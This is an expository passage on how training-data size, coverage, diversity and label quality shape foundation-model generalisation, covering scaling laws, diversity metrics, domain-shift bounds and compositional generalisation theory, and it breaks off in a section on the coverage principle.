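# How the size, coverage, diversity and label quality of training data shape the generalisation of foundation models

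## What the dataset properties are and how they are measured

A foundation model is a large machine-learning model that developers train on a broad corpus and then adapt or prompt for many tasks. The language models behind chat assistants are the best-known kind, and others learn to match images with captions. Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, usually uses text, images or image-caption pairs from the web. Models that train on more data tend to perform better, but it is harder to say which other measurable properties of a corpus predict how well a model will handle inputs it never trained on.

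### Tokens and loss

A language model processes and predicts text in tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word. Given the start of a document, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training program compares these probabilities with the token that actually follows, then adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers inside it, often billions of them) so that the model would give that token a slightly higher probability.

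Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token, so lower is better. On a single token it equals −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6. The loss on a whole text is the average over its tokens. It cannot reach zero on real text, because a sentence that begins "We had dinner with" has many reasonable continuations and no reader could know which one the writer chose.

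### Three senses of generalisation

Generalisation is performance on inputs that were not in the training data, and it takes three forms. The least demanding is performance on new inputs of the same kind, as when a model trained on a million news articles predicts another article from the same newspapers. The second is performance under distribution shift, a systematic difference between training and test data, as when the same model is tested on legal contracts. The third is compositional generalisation, which is success on new combinations of familiar parts. For example, a model generalises compositionally if it recognises a red square after training on images that include red circles and blue squares but no red squares.

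Loss on held-out news articles measures only how well a model predicts more news. A model can have low loss on news but fail on contracts (distribution shift) or on new combinations of familiar concepts (recombination), so a study that reports only this loss tests neither. When a model is trained on trillions of tokens of web text, test questions may already be in the training data, a problem researchers call contamination. A good score may then reflect memorisation.

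### Scale, coverage, diversity and label quality

The scale of a dataset is the amount of data in it, counted in tokens, documents or images. A corpus of 10,000 recipes averaging 400 tokens each has 4 million tokens. Coverage is how much of the range of inputs a model will receive is represented in the data. If users will ask about bread and the corpus has no baking recipes, its coverage is poor, even if it has many soup recipes. Diversity is how much the examples differ from one another, so 10,000 dishes from fifty cuisines are much more diverse than 10,000 versions of one pancake recipe. Label quality is how often the target that the model learns to produce is correct. A recipe that sets the oven 100 degrees too high gives the model a wrong target at that point in the text.

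Coverage depends on what people will use the model for, whereas diversity is a property of the corpus alone. The fifty-cuisine corpus is diverse but covers nothing that a lawyer needs. Published work often fails to separate the two. For example, *Scaling Laws Revisited* (Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman, 2025) combines them in a single term. The paper also gives the simplest measure of label quality, in which quality is 0.9 if 10% of the tokens are corrupt, and uses this figure in a formula for loss.

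The term "data quality" is even looser, and the survey *Data Optimization for LLMs* (Wu, 2026) reports that it has no agreed definition. Most studies use it to mean correctness or cleanness, but some treat diversity as a sign of quality and others keep the two separate. Wu also distinguishes a lack of diversity, meaning an absence of meaningful variation, from redundancy, meaning duplication. In web corpora such as Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, between 3 and 14% of tokens appear in near-identical form in several documents. Duplicates raise the token count without adding new text, and the value of training on repeated tokens has to be measured by experiment.

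### What counts as a label

In older machine learning, a person attached a label to each example, such as "cat" to a photograph. Foundation models get their training targets in several ways, and an error means something different in each.

| Training method | The label | Example of a wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the next token | The token that follows in the document | A false date in a web page, or garbled text from a bad scan |
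| Matching images and captions | The pairing of an image with its own caption | A photo of a dog with the caption "IMG_2041" |
| Imitating an answer (fine-tuning) | The example answer, token by token | A fluent solution that reaches the wrong result |
| Earning a reward (reinforcement learning) | A stored answer or an automatic check | A stored answer of 12 where the correct one is 14 |

Label quality is harder to define for next-token prediction than for stored answers. The label is the next token in the document, so it always matches the document but can still be false about the world. Nobody can check trillions of these labels, so developers instead filter out documents that look poor, which is a judgement about style and source as much as about truth. With stored answers, an experimenter can control label quality directly, for example by corrupting exactly 20% of them. In reinforcement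 learning, a wrong stored answer causes the model to lose reward for a correct solution and earn it for an incorrect one.

### Measuring diversity

Dataset size is easy to measure by counting tokens. Diversity is harder, and researchers have proposed dozens of measures for it. One of the easiest to compute is the compression ratio, which is the size of a corpus divided by its size after compression with an ordinary program. Repetitive text compresses more, so a high ratio indicates low diversity. The ratio and counts of distinct word sequences both depend on surface wording, so they treat two paraphrases of one recipe as different texts.

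Newer measures mostly start from embeddings. An embedding model turns each text into a list of several hundred numbers, in effect a point in space, and places texts with similar meanings close together. The most common measure averages the distance *d* between all pairs of the *n* points:

mean pairwise distance = 2/(*n*(*n* − 1)) × Σ *d*(*i*, *j*), summed over all pairs *i* < *j*

Clustering measures sort the points into groups, then compute how evenly the texts are spread across the groups or how far they lie from their group's centre. The Vendi score takes the table of similarities between all pairs of texts, computes its eigenvalues λ, scales them to sum to 1, and returns exp(−Σ λ ln λ), an effective number of distinct texts. Four identical texts score 1, four unrelated texts score 4, and two unrelated pairs of duplicates score 2. Researchers can also ask a language model to judge how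 varied a set of texts is, but the result depends on the model and the wording of the prompt.

These measures can change by very different amounts when the same change is made to a dataset. Suppose a corpus consists of ten equal-sized groups of near-duplicates, and the groups have nothing in common with each other. The mean pairwise distance is then about 0.9, on a scale where 1 means unrelated, and the Vendi score is about 10. Doubling the number of groups raises the mean distance to 0.95 and the Vendi score to 20.

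Su, Wegmann and colleagues (October 2026) tested 21 embedding-based measures of diversity in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*. They split diversity into variety (how many categories a dataset has), balance (how evenly the items fill them) and disparity (how far apart the categories are). For each component, they built a series of five datasets of 10,000 items each, varying only that component. They made one version of each series from simulated points and another from Wikipedia sentences. They scored each measure by the rank correlation between its ordering of the five datasets and the correct one, where 1 is a perfect match.

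On simulated points, six measures scored at least 0.9 on all three components, but none did on Wikipedia sentences. Mean pairwise distance, the popular choice, fell to about half its simulated score, and the team advises against it. Graph Entropy had the best average on Wikipedia, 0.88. It computes how evenly each text's distances to all the others are spread and adds up the results. The Vendi score averaged 0.77 there and is the team's second choice overall because it remained reliable across embedding models. No measure tracked only one component, so a higher score could mean either that a corpus has more topics or that it covers the same ones more evenly. Switching to another semantic embedding model lowered Graph Entropy's score on disparity from 0.80 to 0.50.

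*emb-diversity* (Su, Velayuthan and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper on software for computing such scores, reports a Vendi score of 90 for a sample of 1,000 lines of news. Samples of the same size that mixed in scientific abstracts, GitHub text and YouTube text reached 203, but YouTube lines alone scored 193, so a single source could provide nearly all of that gain. The paper also compares essays by people and by language models on the same topics. With an embedding of meaning, the human essays scored 89 and the model essays 84. With an embedding of writing style, they scored 3.3 and 1.6. Calling a dataset "diverse" therefore tells readers little unless the report specifies how its texts differ.

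The benchmark tests whether a measure orders datasets correctly. A measure could pass this test and still be useless for predicting which corpus trains a better model.

### The Chinchilla formula

For scale, researchers have something more exact: scaling laws, fitted formulas that give loss as a function of model size and data. The best known comes from Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, who trained over 400 language models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, most of them on between 5 and 500 billion tokens. It takes its name from Chinchilla, the model they then built. With *N* parameters and *D* training tokens, the loss is

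*L* = *A*/*N*^0.34 + *B*/*D*^0.28 + *E*

*E* is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited data, an estimate of how unpredictable text itself is. The term with *N* is the loss added by the model's finite size, and the term with *D* is the loss added by training on finite data. The 2022 constants were *A* = 406.4, *B* = 410.7 and *E* = 1.69, and are now mainly of historical interest.

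When *D* increases from 1 trillion to 10 trillion tokens, the data term falls from about 0.18 (410.7/2,291) to about 0.09 (410.7/4,365). For a model with 70 billion parameters, the size term stays at about 0.08, so the total falls from roughly 1.95 to 1.87. Each further tenfold increase removes a little under half of the remaining data term. Both corpora are larger than those used for the fit, so these figures are extrapolations.

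The constants have not aged well. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered about 240 of the original data points from the colours in a published chart and fitted the formula again. They found that the 2022 fitting program had stopped too early. The published exponent was also a rounded one, and rounding 0.2849 to 0.28 inflates the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. Their own version is

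*L* = 482.01/*N*^0.3478 + 2085.43/*D*^0.3658 + 1.8172

Here the same tenfold increase in data reduces the data term from about 0.085 to 0.037, a predicted gain a little over half of what the 2022 constants imply. Even these numbers are uncertain, since the standard error on the coefficient of 2085 is about 1,293.

Later work questions the formula as well as its constants. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) finds that general-purpose curve fitting predicts held-out runs better than the formula does on the same recovered data. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a different way of combining *N* and *D*, which roughly halved the error in extrapolating to more data on one full set of published runs. *Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) has the most worrying result for anyone who relies on extrapolation. For four published sets of runs, Mlodozeniec and Frei looked for alternative constants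 that matched the observed losses at least as well as the standard fit, then extended the curves to 300 times the largest training budget. The extreme curves differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the compute needed to reach the same loss.

More data keeps helping, but by less each time. This general pattern is better established than any forecast based on it. *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025) describes models of 8 and 70 billion parameters that were still improving after 15 trillion tokens, far more than the 2022 runs used.

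The formula has no term for coverage, diversity or label quality. *D* only counts tokens, so a billion tokens of recipes count the same as a billion tokens from a library. Any effect of a corpus's make-up must therefore appear in the fitted constants. In *Neural Scaling Universality*, Liu and Gore (2026) argue that it changes multipliers such as *B* and leaves the exponents near one third, but this is a position paper, and they say the hypothesis needs more testing. The formula also covers only the least demanding sense of generalisation. In this kind of pretraining, a model sees most text only once, so *L* is close to the loss on new text of the same kind. The formula does not estimate performance on shifted data or new combinations.

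### Kinds of evidence

Researchers study the other three properties in several ways. Mathematical theory derives what must happen under stated assumptions, so its results apply to real corpora only to the extent that those assumptions match them. In experiments on artificial tasks, researchers generate every example and know exactly which combinations are missing, but the models are often small and the tasks simple. In fine-tuning and reinforcement learning experiments, researchers can corrupt a known share of the answers used to train a realistic model. Because these experiments start from a pretrained model, they cannot show what the same errors would have done in pretraining.

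For pretraining, the main distinction is between studies that change a corpus and studies that only observe one. Suppose that, across existing models, those trained on more medical text answer more medical questions correctly. Their corpora may also be larger, more recent and more carefully cleaned, and any of these differences could explain the correlation. To test the effect of the medical text, a researcher trains the same model twice for the same number of tokens, replacing only the medical text in one of the runs. If the results differ by more than the usual run-to-run variation, the difference is an effect of the replacement.

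Such runs are expensive, so most use models far smaller than the models people care about. They also rarely change only one property. With a fixed token budget, adding medical text means removing other text. A stricter filter on a fixed crawl may raise label quality, but it also reduces scale and can reduce diversity and coverage, so the experiment alone measures only the net effect of these changes.

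## Theories of how much more data should help

In the Chinchilla formula, the part of the loss that comes from limited data falls as a power of the number of tokens. If the exponent is α, doubling the data multiplies this part by 2^−α, which cuts it by half when α is 1, by 18% when α is 0.28, and by only 7% when α is 0.1. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated their exponent by fitting a curve to finished training runs, which does not explain why it has that value. Some theorists attribute the value to the statistics of text, and others to the way models learn. Like the formula, their theories cover only the loss on new text of the same kind as the training data.

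### Why returns diminish

A program that only counted word sequences would improve faster with more data than language models do. If it estimated how often "oven" follows "the" from *D* observations, its typical error would be proportional to 1/√*D*. The excess loss depends on the square of that error, so it falls as 1/*D*, which is an exponent of 1. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* uses this case as a baseline. Exponents for real text are mostly between 0.1 and 0.5. Many theories explain the difference by assuming that text contains a practically endless number of regularities, each harder to learn than the one before.

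Sharma and Kaplan, and later Bahri and colleagues, gave this idea a geometric form. In their account, the data lie on a surface whose dimension *d*, the data's intrinsic dimension, is far lower than that of the space of all possible inputs. A model does well on a new point if it has trained on points nearby. With *D* points on the surface, the typical gap between neighbours shrinks as *D*^(−1/*d*). Halving the gap takes four times as much data in two dimensions and 1,024 times as much in ten, so a higher intrinsic dimension means a smaller exponent. The account suits images better than text because, as *On the origin of neural scaling laws* points out, sequences of discrete tokens have no obvious surface to lie on.

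### Rare words and rare skills

A different account starts from Zipf's law, the observation that the *k*-th most common word in a text has a frequency roughly proportional to 1/*k*. Michaud and colleagues (2023) apply the same idea to skills. A few skills are useful in almost every document, many others are useful only occasionally, and a model learns the common ones first.

Dębowski (2025), in *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis*, describes a toy text in which each token states a yes-or-no question and its answer, which never changes. The *k*-th most common question appears with frequency proportional to 1/*k*^*a*. A model answers correctly if it has seen the question before, and otherwise guesses. The number of different questions it has seen after *t* tokens grows as *t*^(1/*a*). The excess loss is proportional to the chance that the next question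 is new, which is the rate at which this number grows, *t*^(1/*a* − 1). The data exponent is therefore 1 − 1/*a*, or 0.2 if *a* is 1.25. If memory is the constraint instead, the excess loss of a model that stores the answers to the *N* most common questions falls as *N*^−(*a* − 1), which gives an exponent of 0.25 for the same *a*.

Dębowski builds a longer argument because real text is not a list of independent questions. Zipf's law leads to Heaps' law, by which the number of different words in a text grows as a power of its length. Heaps' law leads to Hilberg's hypothesis that the information in a text is a fixed amount per token plus an extra part that grows as a power of the text's length. The scaling law follows from that extra part. Each step needs its own assumptions. Estimates from a compression program put Hilberg's exponent at about 0.8 across many languages, which again gives a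 data exponent of 0.2.

The figure of 0.2 does not match the measurements well. Kaplan and colleagues (2020) reported 0.095, but they assumed a loss floor of zero. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) say in *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions* that this assumption may have made the exponent too small. The Chinchilla runs give 0.28 or 0.37 depending on the fit, both above 0.2. The argument also requires the data exponent to be smaller than the exponent for model size. The original Chinchilla constants satisfy this condition, but the refit by Besiroglu and colleagues reverses the order.

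### How far back a corpus lets a model look

*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) explains the benefit of more data through the distance between words rather than through rarity. In a recipe, "preheat" makes "oven" much more likely a few words later and slightly more likely several sentences later. A model can learn only the strong, short-range links from a small corpus, but with more data it can also learn the weak links between distant words and so use more of the preceding text.

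A table with one row and one column for each token in the vocabulary measures the links between tokens *n* positions apart. For each pair of tokens, it lists how often the second appears *n* positions after the first, minus how often it would do so by chance. The table's largest singular value measures the strongest association at that distance, and it falls roughly as *n*^−β.

A corpus of *P* tokens gives only an estimate of this table, with sampling noise of about 1/√*P*. An association at distance *n* can be detected only if *n*^−β is larger than this noise, so *n* must be below about *P*^(1/(2β)). This limit is the model's prediction horizon. If β is 0.88, ten times as much text makes the horizon 3.7 times as long.

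A longer horizon is useful because earlier tokens reduce uncertainty about the next one. The remaining uncertainty given *n* preceding tokens is the lowest loss that any predictor could reach with that much context. It approaches its floor as *n*^−γ. Putting the horizon in place of *n* gives the result:

excess loss ∝ *P*^(−γ/(2β))

This last step assumes that a model quickly learns to use a link once the corpus reveals it. If its errors within the horizon fall only as *P*^−δ, the exponent is the smaller of δ and γ/(2β). In this theory, the text alone therefore determines the exponent only for models that learn fast enough. Cagnetta and colleagues expect shallow networks and models that count short word sequences to learn too slowly for the formula to hold.

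They measured both quantities on TinyStories, a set of short stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and on WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles.

| Corpus | β | γ | Predicted exponent, γ/(2β) | Excess loss removed by doubling the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 12% |
| WikiText | 0.94 ± 0.16 | 0.265 ± 0.016 | 0.141 ± 0.025 | 9% |

At these rates, halving the excess loss takes about 42 times as much text for data like TinyStories and about 136 times as much for data like WikiText. Researchers can also measure β and γ as properties of a corpus. Both describe how dependencies are spread along a text, whereas the usual diversity measures compare whole texts with one another.

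Counting is enough to measure β but not γ, because there are far too many possible contexts to count. The team instead trained models on larger and larger slices of each corpus and used their loss at each context length as an upper estimate of the true uncertainty. Two transformer designs, a non-transformer called Mamba and a count-based model gave matching curves for TinyStories, which suggests that γ is a property of the text. The WikiText figures are weaker because the central value of γ rests on three context lengths, and because the correlations decay in two stages and the team used only the first, up to 32 tokens.

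### How well the prediction held

The most detailed test compares loss curves for separate context lengths. As the corpus grows, loss given 4 preceding tokens follows quite a different curve from loss given 64. According to the theory, dividing *P* by *n*^(2β) and multiplying the loss by *n*^γ should make the curves coincide. Cagnetta and colleagues found that the curves did coincide on both corpora, and that the match was visibly worse with values of β outside the measured range. The exception was a LLaMA-style model on TinyStories, whose curves lined up best with β between 0.6 and 0.7.

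They also fitted the slope of the overall loss. On TinyStories, the five smallest datasets gave a 95% interval of 0.177 to 0.195, which matched the prediction. With all twelve datasets, the interval was 0.149 to 0.175, mostly below the predicted range. The team expects such a shortfall when the horizon approaches the longest context a model can process. On WikiText, all eight datasets gave 0.147 to 0.161, within the fairly wide predicted range of 0.116 to 0.166. For contexts of up to 12 tokens, losses on TinyStories approached their floors faster than the overall loss fell, which supports the assumption about fast learning.

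The main GPT-2-style model had 98 million parameters, and the largest of that design had 600 million. Even the largest datasets extended the horizon to only a few tens of tokens, or a few sentences. Current developers train on trillions of tokens and allow contexts of over 100,000 tokens, and nobody knows whether β and γ keep their values over such distances. *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that they do, because the uncertainty of Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 models on a web corpus at first fell faster than a power law as the context grew. These models had trained on other data, however, so their loss is an imperfect guide to the statistics of that corpus. The effect of distance may vary less between corpora than the fall in uncertainty does. *A scaling law of contextual persistence in human language* (2026) finds that the influence of earlier text falls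 roughly as 1/distance in ten corpora, with a mean exponent of 1.04. This exponent is not β, but if β were equally stable, differences in the scaling exponent would come mostly from γ.

The predicted exponents are also well below those of the Chinchilla runs, and part of the gap may come from the fitting method. The curve-matching test multiplies the whole loss by *n*^γ, as if its floor were zero, and the straight-line fits on logarithmic axes that give the overall slopes make the same assumption. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* shows that leaving out the floor can shrink a fitted exponent by more than half. The predicted and measured exponents could therefore agree even if both are too low.

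The results allow a rough comparison with Dębowski, since γ is another way of expressing Hilberg's hypothesis. By Dębowski's reasoning, the data exponent would equal γ, which is 0.325 for TinyStories. The measured slope is a little over half of that. The comparison is not decisive, because the team fitted γ on contexts of at most 16 tokens and Hilberg's hypothesis concerns much longer stretches of text.

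### Power laws from data that contain none

All these theories assume a power law in the data and derive one in the loss. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov tested whether the one in the data is necessary. They built a random network of about 8,000 nodes and 50,000 links and generated sequences by stepping from node to node at random, with each node serving as a token. The next token depended only on the current one, all nodes had similar numbers of links, and correlations decayed exponentially. The loss of small transformers trained on these sequences still fell as a power of dataset size, with an average exponent of 0.75. A power-law fit had about one twenty-fourth the squared error of the best exponential fit.

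They then made the data more like language in stages. For the first stage they generated text from the frequencies of word pairs on the web, and for the next two they used the output of very small language models. All the results below come from two-layer transformers with a context of 50 tokens.

| Training sequences | Data exponent | Model-size exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Random walk on a random network | 0.75 | 1.03 |
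| Text generated from word-pair frequencies | 0.55 | 0.98 |
| Output of a one-layer language model | 0.47 | 0.55 |
| Output of a two-layer language model | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Educational web text | 0.41 | 0.50 |

A power law in the loss is therefore not evidence of a power law in the data. But the result does not refute Cagnetta and colleagues. In a random walk, looking back more than one step does not improve prediction, so the horizon reaches its full useful length almost at once. Any remaining excess loss comes from errors within the horizon, which their theory describes with a separate exponent, δ. The random walks show that the decline of these errors can produce a power law by itself. In language, the slower growth of the horizon could still determine how fast the loss falls overall. The exponent of 0.75 also needs an explanation, because simple counting would give an exponent of 1. Barkeshli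 and colleagues caution that their fits were sensitive to the range of data used and that the random-network results depended on careful tuning.

### Causes inside the model

One candidate is the softmax function, which a language model uses to turn each token's score into a probability. Softmax raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total, so no token gets a probability of exactly 1. At many points in a text only a few continuations are plausible, and the model has to keep enlarging its scores to match such a peaked distribution.

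Liu and colleagues worked out how long this takes in a one-layer model. If *b* is the typical size of the scores, the excess loss is roughly proportional to 1/*b* and the gradient is roughly proportional to 1/*b*². The gradient sets how fast the scores grow, so *b* grows as the cube root of training time, and the excess loss falls as time^(−1/3). When a model sees each text once, training time is proportional to the amount of data, so the data exponent is also one third. The result was the same when the inputs had power-law structure.

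Kühn, Thelge and Rosenow (2026) gave a different derivation of the same exponent in *A Boundary-Layer Mechanism for One-Third Scaling in Online Softmax Classification*. As the scores grow, examples with a clear answer stop contributing to learning. Only examples where two answers nearly tie still contribute, and their share shrinks as 1/*b*. They regard this mechanism as complementary to explanations based on data statistics. Transformers also use softmax in their attention layers, and *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate* (2026) derives a one-third term for those too.

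Liu and colleagues analysed real models from Pythia, a family of language models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters whose developers published copies saved during training. When Liu and Gore fitted the exponent freely for four of these models, they got values between 0.31 and 0.37. The Pythia models all trained on one corpus, so they cannot show that the exponent is the same for every corpus, but the OLMo models, which trained on different text, gave similar results.

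These fits also follow the loss within single training runs rather than comparing runs on different amounts of data. *Optimizer-dependent training dynamics converge to the same one-third optimal data scaling* (Lee, Basil and colleagues, 2026) shows that the two approaches can give different results. With Adam, a standard training algorithm, no single exponent described the runs of a one-layer model. When Lee and colleagues chose the best settings for each amount of data, Adam and plain gradient descent both gave an exponent of 0.341, and five other algorithms were consistent with one third. The choice of algorithm may matter more for the model-size exponent, which it changed in the simplified regression experiments in *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws* (Ramani and Jain, 2026).

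Superposition offers an explanation of why larger models do better, but it has no direct bearing on why more data helps. In superposition, a model represents far more features than it has internal dimensions, so their representations overlap and interfere. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, trained a toy model to store features of varying frequency. When it stored only the most common features, the scaling exponent depended on the features' frequencies, as in the Zipf account. When it stored them all with overlaps, the loss fell in inverse proportion to the model's width for a wide range of frequency distributions. Four families of open language models matched the second case. This weakens the Zipf explanation of why larger models do better, although Zipf-like frequencies can still matter when width is the limit. Enoch and Dohmatob (2026), in *Exact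 Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model*, use such frequencies to derive a law relating loss to width that closely fits two text datasets.

### Observations that would separate the accounts

Whether the corpus can change the exponent matters in practice. With an exponent of 0.185, a thousandfold increase in data leaves 28% of the excess loss, and with 0.141 it leaves 38%. If corpora differ only in a multiplier, as Liu and Gore argue, a better corpus lowers excess loss by the same proportion at every scale.

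The most direct test is to train the same kind of model on corpora with different β and γ, tune each run separately and subtract the floor before fitting. The slopes will differ by amounts that researchers can calculate beforehand if the statistics of text set the exponent, but will all approach one third if softmax sets it. The existing small runs favour the first outcome. Over the eight smallest datasets, Cagnetta and colleagues measured non-overlapping ranges of slopes, 0.173 to 0.185 on TinyStories and 0.147 to 0.161 on WikiText.

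In response, Liu and Gore suggest that such low exponents occur early in training, when a model's predictions are still spread over many tokens, and that the slope steepens to one third as the predictions sharpen. Much longer runs on the same two kinds of text could settle whether they are right. Synthetic text would give a cleaner test, because an experimenter could change β while keeping the next token equally predictable.

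Training on repeated data would also help tell these theories apart, because it adds training steps without adding new text. If Cagnetta and colleagues are right, more passes over a fixed corpus cannot make weak correlations distinguishable from sampling noise, so the loss should level off at a value set by the number of distinct tokens. Liu and Gore argue that the number of steps is the limit, in which case further passes over a sufficiently large and varied corpus could keep lowering the loss.

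## Theories of what gaps and errors in the data cost

Scaling theories predict the loss on new text of the same kind as the training data, and they treat every training token as equally correct. Other branches of learning theory deal with inputs missing from the training data and with incorrect targets.

### A bound on error under distribution shift

A spam filter that learned from one group's email may do worse for a new user, who receives different messages and may disagree about what counts as spam. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, use this example to introduce the best-known bound on the damage. They call the training distribution the source and the new one the target. For every yes-or-no rule *h* that a model could learn,

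target error(*h*) ≤ source error(*h*) + *d*/2 + λ

The distance *d* depends on how often pairs of rules disagree with each other. Each pair disagrees on some fraction of source messages and some fraction of target messages, and *d*/2 is the largest difference between these two fractions over all pairs, so it lies between 0 and 1. The last term, λ, is the smallest sum of source error and target error that any single rule achieves. Suppose a filter errs on 3% of source messages, *d*/2 is 0.05, and the rule with the smallest sum errs on 1% of messages in each domain. The filter then errs on at most 3% + 5% + 2% = 10% of the new user's messages.

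The proof compares *h* with the shared rule. On the target, *h* can be wrong only where the shared rule is wrong or where the two disagree. They disagree at most *d*/2 more often on the target than on the source, and their rate of disagreement on the source is at most the sum of their error rates there. Combining these limits gives the bound.

Researchers can estimate *d* without target labels by training a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs, but they cannot estimate λ that way. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) points out that making the two sets of inputs look alike may not be enough if no rule fits both.

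The same theory gives a reason to include some target data in training. If training minimises a weighted error, with weight α on target examples and 1 − α on source examples, this error differs from the target error by at most (1 − α)(*d*/2 + λ). Raising α lowers this limit, but it also makes the result depend more on the target sample, which may be small and noisy.

### Why the bound says little about large models

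*Transferability in Deep Learning* (2022) says the bound is loose because the distance is a worst case over pairs of rules. A large network can represent a vast number of rules. If it can tell recipes from contracts, it can probably also represent two rules that agree on every recipe and give opposite answers on every contract. Then *d*/2 is 1, and the bound allows an error of 100% or more.

Estimating *d* from samples adds a further term, 4√((2*v* ln(2*m*) + ln(2/δ))/*m*), where *m* is the number of unlabelled examples from each domain, δ is the probability that the bound fails, and *v* is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the available rules can label in every possible way. With a VC dimension of one million and a billion examples from each domain, this term alone is about 0.83.

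Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, say that earlier error bounds for deep networks under distribution shift are either vacuous in practice or only estimates that can fall far below the true error. They obtain a much tighter bound by training one classifier to disagree with another, and it gave useful guarantees on a wide range of benchmarks. The bound relies on a condition that held in practically all their tests. But computing it requires a trained model and unlabelled test data, so a developer cannot use it to choose a corpus before training.

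### Shifts in inputs and shifts in answers

If a spam filter's new user differs only in receiving more newsletters, the inputs have changed but the right answers have not. Researchers call this covariate shift, and better coverage can fix it. If the new user wants newsletters that everyone else marks as spam, the right answer for the same input has changed. This is concept shift, and more data from the old users will not help. Concept shift also affects a language model when someone asks for the motorway speed limit without naming a country. If they name the country, the problem becomes one of coverage, because the model only needs to have been trained on text about that country.

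Covariate shift and concept shift are harder to tell apart when source and target inputs do not overlap, because there is no shared input on which to compare answers. *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2025) shows that existing bounds become loose in this case and cannot be estimated from samples. Its replacement bound uses optimal transport, which pairs points in one distribution with points in the other at the lowest total transport cost.

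*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) shows that no learner with only source data can do well on every target problem. Two target problems can agree on every source input and have opposite answers everywhere else. The training data are the same for both, so a learner returns the same model for both, and that model must do badly on at least one. Success outside the covered range, and any bound that guarantees it, therefore depends on some assumption about how new inputs relate to old ones.

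### Which combinations must appear in training

One such assumption is that inputs consist of parts that combine in a fixed way. Wiedemer, Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Generalization from First Principles*, work out what it allows, using images of two simple shapes called sprites. Five numbers describe each sprite: its horizontal position, vertical position, shape, size and colour. A program draws each sprite separately, and a composition function *C* overlays the drawings:

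image = *C*(φ₁(*z*₁), φ₂(*z*₂))

Here *z*₁ and *z*₂ are the descriptions of the sprites, and φ₁ and φ₂ are the drawing steps. The model receives the descriptions and has to produce the image.

The simplest case is one where *C* just adds the two drawings, pixel by pixel. Let *a* and *b* be base settings for the two sprites, and *A* and *B* any other settings. Then

image(*A*, *B*) = image(*A*, *b*) + image(*a*, *B*) − image(*a*, *b*)

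Three training images are enough to determine one that the model has never seen. Two sprites with 100 settings each give 10,000 pairings, but training needs to include only the 199 in which at least one sprite has its base setting.

For more complicated composition functions, Wiedemer and colleagues require the training data to meet two conditions. Compositional support means that every setting of every part that occurs in the test also occurs in training, though it need not occur in every pairing. Sufficient support means that each part appears in enough different pairings to reveal it completely. If one sprite can hide another, for instance, every pixel of the hidden sprite must be visible in at least one training image. The number of pairings needed depends on how the parts interact.

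They proved that a model is right on every combination if the data meet both conditions, the model uses the true composition function, and it fits the training distribution perfectly. The theorem also has technical requirements, mainly that the functions are smooth. They tested it with 100,000 training images per run. The scores below are R², the share of the variation in the images that the model reproduces. A negative score means the model does worse than if it always produced the average image.

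| Pairings in training | Model | Score on all pairings |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample of all pairings | Ordinary network | 0.93 |
| One sprite always near a base setting | Ordinary network | −0.50 |
| One sprite always near a base setting | Network with built-in composition | 0.95 |
| The same, with a range of settings missing | Network with built-in composition | 0.90 |
| Sprites always very similar to each other | Network with built-in composition | 0.59 |

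The ordinary network that scored −0.50 had scored 0.95 on new images with the same kinds of pairing as in training, so a standard held-out test would not have revealed the failure. In the run with missing settings, the errors occurred exactly where the settings were missing. In the last row, one sprite always hid part of the other, and results varied widely between runs. A version with transparent sprites scored 0.98 even though no training set for it could meet the second condition. The conditions are therefore sufficient but not necessary.

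The theory is hard to apply to language, where nobody knows the composition function in advance. It also gives no guarantee for a model that fits the training distribution well but not perfectly. *A Theoretical Analysis of Provable Compositional Generalization in Neural Networks* (2025) does not require a known composition function and gives a necessary and sufficient condition for compositional generalisation. Among other things, the network's computations must match the way the parts combine. Training data that covers the parts is therefore not enough without a suitable network, which is consistent with the contrast between the two networks in the table. How many pairings ordinary networks need is a question for experiments on artificial tasks.

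### Probability on good responses

A language model may have learned from thousands of problems like the one in a prompt and still give the correct solution a tiny probability. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) study this gap in *The Coverage Principle*. They define coverage as how much probability a model places on good responses, which is different from coverage of the input space, or which prompts the corpus represents. A corpus with every type of algebra problem but only wrong solutions would cover the inputs well but still produce a model with poor coverage in their sense.

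Let π be a source of good responses and π̂ the model. Their coverage profile is

Cov_*N* = the probability, for a random prompt *x* and a response *y* drawn from π, that π(*y*|*x*)/π̂(*y*|*x*) ≥ *N*

Despite the name, it measures the share of good responses that the model fails to cover, so a lower value is better. If π always produces one particular solution and the model assigns it a probability of 1 in 1,000, the ratio is 1,000. The solution counts as uncovered when *N* is 100 and as covered when *N* is 2,000.

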